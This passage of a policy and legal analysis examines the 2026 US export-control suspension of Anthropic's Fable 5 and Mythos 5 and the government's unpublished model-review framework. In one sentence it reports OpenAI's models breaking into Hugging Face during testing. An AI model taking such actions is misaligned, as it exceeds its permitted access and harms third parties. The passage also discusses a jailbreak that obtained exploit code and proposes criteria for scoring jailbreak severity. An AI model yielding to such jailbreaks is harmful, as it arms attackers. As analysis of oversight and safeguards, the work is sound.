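Kessler did not develop his point about regulation, but others have made parts of the argument. The most persuasive part is the need for speed. A foreign agent who gets working attack code from a model keeps it even if the government acts a week later, whereas officials can lift a suspension. Loveless, an export lawyer, argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that halting access first and settling the technical merits afterwards is the conservative course, and calls the government's case persuasive. BIS can send an "is informed" letter in an afternoon, while making a rule usually takes months if it first publishes a draft and takes comments.

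Officials also have a reason to keep quiet about weaknesses. If Lutnick had described the jailbreak in a public order before Anthropic blocked it, he would have told attackers what to try. Even stating precisely what evidence a restriction requires could show attackers which abilities the government thinks it cannot defend against.

Technical rules also age quickly. A rule against any model that could produce the exploit code in Amazon's report would have covered much of what was already on the market, because even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller and older models, could produce it, according to Anthropic's later tests. A rule limited to the abilities of the strongest model in April might have covered a rival's model by the end of June. An official who judges each case can compare a new model with what attackers have at the time.

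These are good reasons to let officials act before every fact is settled and to keep some facts secret, but weaker reasons to have no procedure at all. The need for speed had mostly passed once both models were offline, yet negotiations continued for another two and a half weeks without a published standard. Setting a deadline for reviewing an emergency order would not have revealed how to carry out a cyberattack, and the deadline would not have become outdated when the next model came out.

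### Anthropic's reply and the evidence

Anthropic disputed that Fable 5 was dangerous, not that the government should be able to block a dangerous model. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the findings as a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

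By June 30 Anthropic had studied the report with Amazon and the government, and it published more specific results. It wrote that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models it tried could also write the one piece of exploit code in the report. One of the eight was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, Chinese military intelligence did not need Fable 5 for anything in Amazon's report.

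Anthropic's June 12 statement had mentioned finding vulnerabilities but not the exploit code. Sacks may have meant this code when he spoke of a cyber weapon. If so, his phrase has some basis, but the code exploits a single flaw and eight other models can write it, so it is a poor reason to take this model off the market.

Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, is the only named outside expert known to have assessed the report, and she sided with Anthropic. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the Amazon researchers had written. She thought the researchers had obtained the kind of help that defenders need from AI and that the model was meant to give. However, Anthropic had given her the report, and she could not judge any intelligence that officials held. The open letter from security executives and experts is good evidence of what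 people in the field thought of the order, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because most signatories had probably not seen Amazon's findings.

Anthropic later reported that CAISI had a high opinion of the old safeguards. If CAISI already held that opinion on June 12, it is hard to see how its assessment supported the directive, as Kessler implied it did. But CAISI may have formed that opinion only afterwards. It could clear this up by publishing a short summary without technical details.

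The public evidence on the jailbreak favours Anthropic, although nearly all of it came from or through the company. Anthropic's tests are specific enough for Amazon or the government to repeat. Officials have replied with general characterisations, and Kessler did not say at the hearing that government testers had reached a different result. There is much less public evidence on whether a foreign intelligence service was trying to get at the models, which officials might know from classified sources.

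Critics suspected another motive. According to Rozenshtein, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who briefly served in the administration, wrote on X that he could not tell whether the directive was "lawfare" against the company or extreme hawkishness. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. The quick settlement gives his denial some support, since officials who wanted to ruin Anthropic could have kept the controls in place longer.

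### What the settlement suggests

Anthropic's June 30 statement and Lutnick's short announcements are the main public sources on the terms. The new classifier was the part that dealt with the jailbreak.

Anthropic built the classifier in under three weeks, so Sacks was right that the problem "should be easily resolved", and a voluntary pause in June might have done the company no more harm than the directive did. But according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials first insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. They later accepted a fix for one technique, although Anthropic still maintained that perfect resistance was probably impossible. The officials had either come to share Anthropic's view of the risk or found that their original demand could not be met.

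The terms reflect the military-intelligence risk less clearly. Anthropic's published commitments do not include a system for checking users' nationality, and Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide. If officials had mainly feared that foreign agents would pose as ordinary customers, they must have decided that the improved safeguards were enough. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations at first, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners, including those abroad. This arrangement fits the concern about diversion, and it left officials with a say over the partner list that had caused the earlier dispute.

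Most of Anthropic's other commitments concern future models and would do little about the flaw that Amazon found. They make more sense as an effort to regain the trust that officials said Anthropic had lost, although some of this cooperation began long before the dispute.

### Telling a jailbreak from a dangerous capability

In their sixth question, the senators ask how officials will distinguish "isolated jailbreaks, remediable vulnerabilities, and capabilities that create unacceptable risk". These are separate issues. The first is how much a technique unlocks, the second is whether the developer can repair a safeguard, and the third is what the model could do if the safeguards failed. Amazon's finding could therefore be isolated and easy to fix even if the model was extremely dangerous. Anthropic and the officials were addressing roughly these different questions, as Anthropic pointed to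 what the jailbreak had released and the officials worried about what else could follow.

Anthropic has proposed a way to score jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn the result into a real attack
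- how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique

The first two criteria are the most useful for deciding whether a jailbreak is isolated. Testers can give the same task to weaker public models, as Anthropic did, and try the same technique on other harmful tasks. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on both. It might score higher on the last, since researchers found it within two days of the launch, though they were professionals looking for it.

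Testers need to attack the model again after a repair to decide whether a weakness is fixable, preferably with variations the developer has not seen. Anthropic's 99% figure for the new classifier covers only the specific technique in the report, so it is weak evidence that the classifier would stop similar ones. It also matters how much legitimate use the repair blocks. A developer can stop almost any jailbreak by making the model refuse every question about software, but then programmers and defenders can't use it for their work.

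Scoring jailbreaks one at a time cannot reveal an unacceptable capability. Evaluators would have to try the model with its safeguards off, estimate how much damage a capable attacker could do with it, and judge whether any available safeguards were good enough for public release. If none are, fixing the latest jailbreak does not help much, and limiting the model to trusted partners makes more sense. Anthropic itself reached that conclusion about Mythos in April. If some are, an isolated jailbreak is a reason to warn the developer and set a deadline, and officials would need evidence of a broader problem before they took the model away from everyone.

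Neither side has said exactly what the threshold is. The official told Axios that the bar was the level of one company's product, which an outsider cannot measure. Anthropic's draft compares a jailbreak with tools that already exist, so the same jailbreak will score lower each year as ordinary models improve, even if it can still do as much damage. The company promises to start work on a fix for the most severe class of jailbreak as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, and officials would reasonably want to step in before such attacks begin.

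## Whether export control law covers access to an AI model

Officials needed legal authority to restrict Fable 5, even if they had good reason to fear it. The five senators asked about that authority in their second question.

It is uncertain whether export control law covers access to an AI model, and no court is known to have ruled on the June 12 directive. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by private letter. Export control law probably covers giving a foreigner a copy of a model's weights, but it is much less clear that it covers letting a foreigner use a chatbot. Nearly all Anthropic customers only use a chatbot.

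### How a private letter creates a licence requirement

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 directs the president to control exports of "items", which the U.S. Code (2018) defines as commodities, software and technology. BIS applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. A company may need a licence under these regulations if BIS has put its product on a control list, or if the company knows that a customer intends a forbidden use for an unlisted product.

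BIS can require a licence even without that knowledge by sending the company an "is informed" letter. The letter tells the company that BIS has judged certain exports to carry an unacceptable risk of ending up in a forbidden use. From then on, the company needs a licence for those exports, whatever it previously believed about its customers. The exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act lets BIS do this without public rulemaking.

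The method itself has a firm legal basis, since 50 U.S.C. 4813(a)(15) provides for telling individual exporters that they need a licence. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick in June asked whether he had relied on that paragraph, according to the letter published by Representative Liccardo's office.

BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Those letters concerned particular customers, and BIS often followed them with public rules. The Anthropic letter covered every foreigner. Rozenshtein points out that it was also the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

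### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick's letter rested on a regulation and a statute, according to the Harvard Law Review. The regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, appears in BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It allows BIS to require a licence for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk that they will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

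The definitions are narrow. A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed services or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. Other government intelligence agencies fall under a different section. The regulation would not cover a criminal gang that used Fable 5 to rob a bank.

Lutnick's order was far broader than this, requiring the same licence for a hospital in Japan as for a Russian military intelligence officer. Commerce's best defence is that BIS may also act against a risk of "diversion", which means it can control a sale to a harmless buyer in one country because the goods can end up with the Russian army. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so any foreign account might be a front.

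This defence is possible, but it makes the word "specific" nearly meaningless. It would let BIS use a regulation about a handful of countries to control almost anything a company sells online. Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible.

The licensing procedure is an equally poor fit. BIS reviews applications under this section with a "presumption of denial", and applicants must include everything they know about the military-intelligence use or user. Anthropic would have had nothing useful to include about an ordinary customer. Its right to apply for licences was therefore worth less than it appeared from the directive.

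The statute at 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1) looks more promising for Commerce, because it lets the department control exports to any country of emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The U.S. Code also allows interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required". But this power covers only technologies that the government has already identified through a process involving the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, among others. That process must consider the development of these technologies abroad and the effect of controls on their development in the United States, and it must include a public comment period.

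The House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed this process. Kessler's testimony that no interagency review took place suggests that Lutnick had not, at least for these two models. The text authorises interim controls only on technology that the process has identified. Commerce could argue that interim controls are meant to apply while the process runs, which would make practical sense but is not what the text provides.

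Commerce might also have cited an older rule. In January 2025, under President Biden, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally remove the entry for model weights until November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The entry was still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Relying on it would have been awkward after the administration had publicly disowned the rule, and a control on weights would not have settled whether customers could use the model.

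### Whether using a model is an export

Under the 2018 act, a company exports an item if it sends the item out of the United States "in any manner". Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country also counts, and is called a deemed export. Lutnick's letter covered both kinds of export, and both require something to pass to a foreign person.

A customer who prompts an AI model receives its reply, but not its weights or source code. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

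BIS's past positions favour Anthropic. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing, in which customers rent computers over the internet, as a service outside the regulations.

The difference is what the user learns. A foreign engineer who opens an American company's secret blueprint online may have received an export, because he learns what it contains. If he rents time on an American computer, he learns nothing about how to build it. Someone who asks Fable 5 to fix a spreadsheet is in much the same position as the renter.

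The regulations treat ordinary software in a similar way. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which machines run. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. A chatbot user gets less than that, because he does not receive the program at all.

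The Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could use an exception for software that is already widely disseminated. This seems weaker to me than the other arguments, because Anthropic had let people use Fable 5 but not download it, and only approved partners could use Mythos 5. The exception is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's best argument, that its users never received the model, because the company would have to argue that it had disseminated the model to them.

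Commerce has two main replies, although it has not made either in public. One concerns distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, have copied its models' abilities this way. If distillation can reproduce much of what a model can do, giving someone access to the model resembles transferring it to them slowly.

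But distillation takes a great many questions, far more than a student asking ten a day would send, so it is a better reason to limit suspicious accounts than to cut off everyone. The object code rule is also a problem for Commerce here, because BIS does not treat a transfer of object code as a deemed export even though source code can be laboriously reconstructed from it.

Commerce's other reply is that the model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. The 2018 act defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item". Rozenshtein argues that this could cover an answer that helps someone build or use a controlled tool for cyberattacks. Release would not be in dispute, because the user plainly receives the answer. This is the more convincing of Commerce's replies, but it covers only some answers. To justify a ban on the whole model, Commerce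 would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not keep those answers from foreigners, which brings back the factual dispute about the jailbreak. Lutnick's letter also named the two models but did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help build.

Other laws would have allowed a narrower order. The 2018 act lets the government control what Americans do for foreign military intelligence services, even when nothing is exported, and a 2021 BIS rule covers activities that support those services. Commerce could probably have used this power to order Anthropic to keep the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, off its models, but not to make it block a student in Ohio.

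The Treasury's sanctions powers cover some services directly, and its Russia sanctions already include certain cloud services. But the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which grants those powers, exempts "informational materials", and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter.

### Four users under three theories

Who needs a licence depends on whether the law treats the weights, a dangerous answer, or any use of the model as the export. The table applies only if Commerce has validly required a licence for all foreign persons and destinations, which is in doubt.

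| User | If the export is the weights | If the export is a dangerous answer | If any use is an export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian engineer at Anthropic in California, with access to the weights | Licence needed | Needed for such answers | Licence needed |
| Brazilian student in Ohio, using the chatbot | Not needed | Needed for such answers | Licence needed |
| French user in Paris | Not needed | Needed for such answers | Licence needed |
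| US citizen in Ohio | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

The engineer is the easiest case for Commerce. The 2025 rule classified weights as technology, and someone who can copy them has the whole model. An opponent could argue that weights are closer to object code, because they are numbers that a machine runs and people can't read, but that argument is untested. If the engineer had a green card or asylum, the 2018 act would not treat him as a foreign person, and he would not need a licence under any of the theories.

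If the student asks for help with an essay, a licence is required only under the broadest theory. If she gets Fable 5 to write working attack code, the answer might count as technology, and the law would treat it as an export to Brazil. The idea of a deemed export isn't needed for the user in Paris, because the answer physically leaves the country. An answer sent to an American on holiday there would count too, since this part of the definition depends on where the item goes, not on the recipient's nationality.

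The citizen in Ohio needs no licence under any reading of export control law, but he lost access to both models because Anthropic could not tell him apart from the student.

Lutnick's letter of June 26 suggests that Commerce was relying on the broadest theory. As Reddie quotes it, the exemption for the organisations on Lutnick's list covered exports of Mythos 5 "including deemed exports and reexports". An analyst at a bank on the list who uses Mythos 5 over the internet presumably never receives its weights, so Commerce would have had no deemed export to exempt unless it counted using the model as one. Anthropic had good reason to accept the exemption without disputing that interpretation, so the letter is evidence of what Commerce believed but not of what a court would decide.

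Commerce's legal case was strongest for cutting off the engineers' access and weakest for cutting off the general public's. Rozenshtein warns that cutting off the engineers could have removed some of the people needed to fix the safeguards.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Five months before the directive, the House passed a bill that would have helped Commerce. The Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control "remote access" alongside exports, passed by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026).

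The full text is in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item over a network from somewhere other than where the item is, if the Commerce Secretary determines that use of the item could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The bill's supporters talked mostly about Chinese companies renting advanced chips, but the definition is not limited to chips and does not require the user to be abroad. If Anthropic's servers were in Virginia, the definition would seem to cover both the student in Ohio and the user in Paris.

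The debate is awkward for Commerce because Michael Lawler, the New York Republican who sponsored the bill, told the House that under existing law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". The sponsors of a Senate version, Republican Dave McCormick and Democrat Ron Wyden, wrote that the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access (Senator McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

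The House bill is weak evidence that the law does not already cover people who use a model over the internet. Legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt. A court would also have to interpret the words that Congress enacted in 2018, and the bill reflects only one chamber's view of them eight years later.

The bill has not become law. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported that the Senate version was still waiting for a vote on July 30 and might pass as part of the annual defence bill. Searches in early December 2026 found no later vote. IAPS, a think tank that favours the bill, criticises the Senate text in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* for defining cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. If the final law covered only rented computing power, it might not help Commerce restrict access to chatbots.

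In November, BIS restricted some remote access without waiting for Congress. Under its new rule, a company needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) presented this as a rule about remote access, but it controls chip exports, which fits the older view that using a computer remotely is not an export. BIS may be moving away from that view, since Morrison Foerster reports that the rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier remote access arrangements. This method would not restrict access to Fable 5 if the chips and the weights both stay in the United States.

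### Legion's lawsuit

*Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-CV-02225, was the most direct chance for a court to settle these questions. Legion LegalTech builds litigation software and claims a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It asked the federal district court in Washington to vacate the directive and signalled that it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported.

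Legion argues that the order exceeds both the 2018 act and the emergency powers law behind sanctions, and that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials, like books or films. The Harvard Law Review treats the protection for such materials as a limit on sanctions but not on the export regulations. But in section 4817, Congress also barred the Commerce Secretary from controlling technology that the sanctions law protects. If a court accepted Legion's description of Fable 5, Commerce could no longer use section 4817 and would have to rely on the military-intelligence regulation alone.

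Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which left the court with no order to vacate. Searches in early December 2026 turned up no ruling, dismissal or settlement. American courts sometimes continue with a case after the government has stopped the disputed conduct, if the government could easily resume it. Kessler's warning in July that BIS still had "tools" to restrict models would help Legion argue that it could.

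The government could reply that the directive did not require Anthropic to cut off Legion's American staff, and that Anthropic chose to. That argument would be harsh, because Anthropic had no practical alternative, but it shows why a developer would be in a better position to sue than a customer, although Anthropic negotiated rather than suing.

### Notice, appeal and court review

The answer to the senators' fifth question is that a company can do very little to contest an "is informed" letter.

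50 U.S.C. 4821 exempts export control functions from sections 551, 553 through 559, and 701 through 706 of title 5, which contain most of the Administrative Procedure Act's protections. These include notice and comment, formal hearings, and the usual court review of whether a decision was arbitrary or beyond an agency's powers. Civil penalties are an exception. Anthropic could demand a hearing if BIS fined it for ignoring the directive, but it had no such right when BIS told it to get a licence.

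The previous export control statute had the same exemption, but it also included a statement that Congress wanted new controls published in draft for public comment "to the extent practicable", according to the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* (2002). The present section has no such statement. It requires the president to give two congressional committees advance notice of changes to the regulations, but a letter to one company does not change the regulations. Exporters' difficulty in getting into court is an old complaint. Cordell's *Judicial Review under the Export Administration Act of 1979* asked whether it was time to "open the courthouse doors" to them.

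A company can still challenge an order in court by arguing that it violates the Constitution or that officials had no power under the statute to issue it. But the second argument is hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend export restrictions on a Chinese clothing company. The company had to show that Commerce had clearly violated the statute, not just that its interpretation was debatable.

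That makes it harder to challenge the directive over the meaning of "release", which is debatable. A challenge under section 4817 might do better, since that section explicitly requires identifying a technology before controlling it. Even then, Commerce could rely on the military-intelligence regulation instead.

The regulations, in BIS's *Appeals and Judicial Review*, also allow an appeal within the agency to the under secretary who runs it. If Anthropic had appealed in June, Kessler, as under secretary, would have had to decide whether his superior had made a mistake.

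Congress set standards that would help the senators' case. Its statement of policy in the 2018 act requires an export control system that is "transparent, predictable, and timely". Under that policy, officials should use controls only as far as necessary, and only after considering their effect on the American economy. Congress also recognised that controls by one country are generally less effective when an item is widely available from foreign sources.

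That last point bears on a distinction between two grounds for restricting a model. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the government can restrict a model because it adds to what an adversary could already do, or simply because it has a dangerous ability. The statute leans towards the first approach, under which Anthropic's finding that a Chinese model could write the same exploit code would matter a great deal. But the policy statement also calls for flexibility to deal with new threats. Because ordinary court review is excluded, a company has little chance of enforcing any of these standards.

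### Requests without an order

Officials did not need any of these laws to ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, because they may ask a company to delay a product and the company may refuse. The exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act probably does not apply to such a request, but that would not have helped OpenAI much. Courts generally review only final decisions with legal consequences, and a mere request has none.

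The legal position would be different if officials had threatened OpenAI. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech that the government dislikes. To rely on that ruling, OpenAI would have had to show that it was threatened, of which there is no public evidence, and that releasing a model counts as speech, which courts have not settled.

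The seventh question also covers demands that a developer change its model. Neither provision in Lutnick's letter gives officials a general power to redesign a model. But officials can require a licence and lift the requirement once they are satisfied, and a company whose product is off the market will usually make the changes they want. Anthropic's new classifier was formally voluntary, and there was probably no order requiring it.

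Some records should still exist. The list of exempted sections omits section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, so people can still request BIS's documents, even if the confidentiality rules for licensing allow it to withhold many of them. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their important decisions, including informal ones. The papers of the president's closest advisers fall under a separate law and usually stay closed until years after he leaves office. But the Office of Science and Technology Policy, one of the two White House offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, accepts freedom-of-information requests, as does the Commerce Department.

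## Whether a review process can be predictable when its rules are unpublished

While officials were negotiating with Anthropic and OpenAI in June, they were also writing a standing framework for reviewing new models. President Trump had ordered it on June 2, and officials finished it by August 1. They have shown it to a small number of companies but have not published it. In their first question, the senators ask, in effect, what standards it sets.

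The unpublished framework reportedly leaves its main terms undefined, so even the companies that have seen it can't be sure which models it covers. Publishing it would help make reviews predictable, but officials would probably also need to define those terms.

### What the executive order provides

The government was testing unreleased models before the order. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in early May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

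A May draft of the White House's order would have asked developers to share their models at least 90 days before public release, according to Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026). Trump planned to sign a draft on May 21 but backed out hours before, reportedly because Sacks had raised concerns. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30. The lobbying firm BGR found only one other notable change, which added the Commerce Secretary to the officials consulted. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, wrote that people still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

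Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury Secretary, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a benchmarking process to test a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides whether a model meets that threshold, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials.

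The Commerce Department advises on the design of the review process through NIST, but the order gives it no part in the NSA director's decision. Yet Commerce can require an export licence, as it did on June 12. A developer could therefore satisfy the NSA and still receive a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick requiring a licence.

The law firm Ropes & Gray said that putting an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial products was a significant choice. Federal agencies typically take public comments when they set standards, but the public can't comment on classified criteria. The firm also warned that foreign developers, or their governments, might object to giving a model to an American signals intelligence agency.

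The order also called for a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give officials access to it for up to 30 days and work with them to choose the trusted partners that will get it early.

In the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners", though press accounts usually describe them as a period before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 roughly followed this pattern before the framework existed.

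The order's only guidance on choosing trusted partners is that early access should promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. A hospital chain that wants to check its own software with a new model can't tell from this whether it may apply or how to do so.

The order also does not specify what happens if reviewers conclude that a model is dangerous. It gives them no power to block the release or to issue a clearance that binds the rest of the government. A developer that cooperates for the full 30 days gets no promise that officials won't intervene afterwards.

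### Why "voluntary" became doubtful

Ten days after Trump signed the order, Lutnick's directive led Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market. The directive did not formally breach the order. Under section 3(c), nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Officials therefore cannot rely on section 3 to impose one, but they can still use the powers other laws give their departments, which section 5(a) expressly preserves. Lutnick cited export control law, so the legality of his directive depends on that law.

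The administration gave up little in section 3(c). As an article in Just Security pointed out, the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory licensing system without a statute, and the order invokes none. Developers also could not sue to enforce section 3(c), because under section 5(c) the order creates no enforceable rights.

Developers had more reason to watch what officials did than to study this wording. By late June, critics with very different politics had concluded that the system was not really voluntary. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI had confirmed an earlier prediction of a "de facto involuntary" approval system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, later called the Anthropic order an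 implicit threat to every future frontier model.

This criticism goes too far if it means that companies have no choice, because a company that declines a review breaks no law. The Congressional Research Service worried instead that major developers might decline and leave gaps in coverage. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the system relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces".

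A developer may stay out of the review, but Kessler warned in July that BIS had "tools" to use against companies that ignored the order, which made declining look risky. Cooperation had not protected Anthropic, which had tested Fable 5 with officials before the launch, so it is hard to tell how much safer a developer would be if it took part.

### A finished framework that officials would not publish

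On August 3, the day the senators wrote, a White House official announced that the framework "was complete by the deadline". The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and the official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies.

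Officials went over the framework with companies at the White House the next day. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, according to Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies have had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The officials also told the companies about plans for a public event later that month to promote the framework, Semafor reported, even though the public could not read it.

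The order does not justify this secrecy. It classifies the benchmarking process and, as Axios reads it, the threshold, but not the framework. The White House official did not claim that the framework was classified, only that the administration would not "broadcast" things "to everyone" just because they were unclassified. The order does not require publication, so the administration may keep the framework private, but that permission is not a reason to do so.

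Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reports that the secrecy has been defended on national security grounds and on the grounds that the framework is still evolving.

### What the framework reportedly contains

Nearly everything known about the contents comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. The table compares their accounts with the order. The right-hand column comes from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), except for the last row, which comes from Axios' September report.

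| Subject | The order | The framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks; no clear definition of either |
| Open-weight models | No separate rule | Excluded; nothing in the framework restricts them after release |
| Version to submit | Not specified | As close to public release as possible |
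| Handling during review | Protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
| Reviewers | The NSA director determines coverage | Various officials, not a single agency |
| Trusted partners | Developer and government select them together | Unclear who qualifies, or whether foreign governments can |
| Public reporting of incidents before release | No provision | No process |

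The two definitions of a covered model don't match. Under the order, coverage depends on cyber capability. The framework's phrase "national security risks" could also include help with biological weapons, so the framework might cover a model that is good at biology and mediocre at hacking, while the order would not. Officials may intend the NSA's threshold to decide which models are covered, but nobody has reported that they do. In September a source summarised the government's definition for Axios as "you know what I mean".

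This vagueness causes few problems for the largest developers, because nobody at OpenAI doubts that its strongest model is a frontier model. But a company a few months behind can't tell from its own test results whether it will need to reserve a month for government review before a launch.

When officials review a nearly finished model, they test something close to what customers will use, but the developer has little time to fix any problems they find. The review also comes too late for dangers that arise while a company is still testing a model, as happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

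Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes the limits on employees' access to mean that a company's own staff would have restricted use of the model during the review. If so, a developer's engineers might be unable to use their best model for a month, which is a large concession for a voluntary programme. But the leaked wording does not specify whether "employees" means the company's staff or the government's.

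Hoefer, who has analyzed export controls on models, described the framework to Axios as a "pre-release cooperation mechanism". If he is right, customers probably could not learn from its full text when officials might pull a model already on sale. A French company that lost access to Fable 5 overnight would learn how the next model reaches the market, but would still not know whether it could lose access to that one too.

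### What has come out since August

Samuel Hammond, the AI policy director at the Foundation for American Innovation, filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework. He argued that final agency decisions like this one are "textbook public records". The nonprofit Protect Democracy made four requests, asking for the framework's text, its legal basis, the names of participating companies, and information about the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws.

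Three weeks later Protect Democracy had received no records, and it sued on September 1. Only the Office of the National Cyber Director had addressed the substance of a request, saying it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources", according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). Protect Democracy wanted the records by September 30, partly because California legislators were working on AI standards without having seen the federal framework. Even if Protect Democracy wins, it may get an incomplete copy, because agencies can withhold classified material and confidential business information.

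Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump on September 9 to release the framework. The signatories of the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), range from Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government. The signatories argued that Congress needs to see the framework while it works on AI legislation.

Two Democratic senators raised concerns about the industry's influence in the October letter that Gold reported. One of them is probably Elizabeth Warren, since her photograph ran with the story. They had some reason to be suspicious, because companies that the framework would cover had received a draft and sent back edits, while officials had mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions. Consulting the large developers was sensible, since officials could hardly write workable terms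 for handling unreleased models without them. But outsiders can't tell whether the companies improved or weakened those terms, because neither the draft nor the final version is public.

The administration had still not released the framework by October 13, and it does not appear to have done so since. On that date Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to the document, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

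### The case for secrecy and the case against it

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would mean little. Publishing a precise threshold could also help attackers. For example, if the NSA treated a model as covered once it could break into a certain kind of power-station controller without human help, publishing that threshold would reveal to a foreign intelligence service which systems the NSA thinks are vulnerable.

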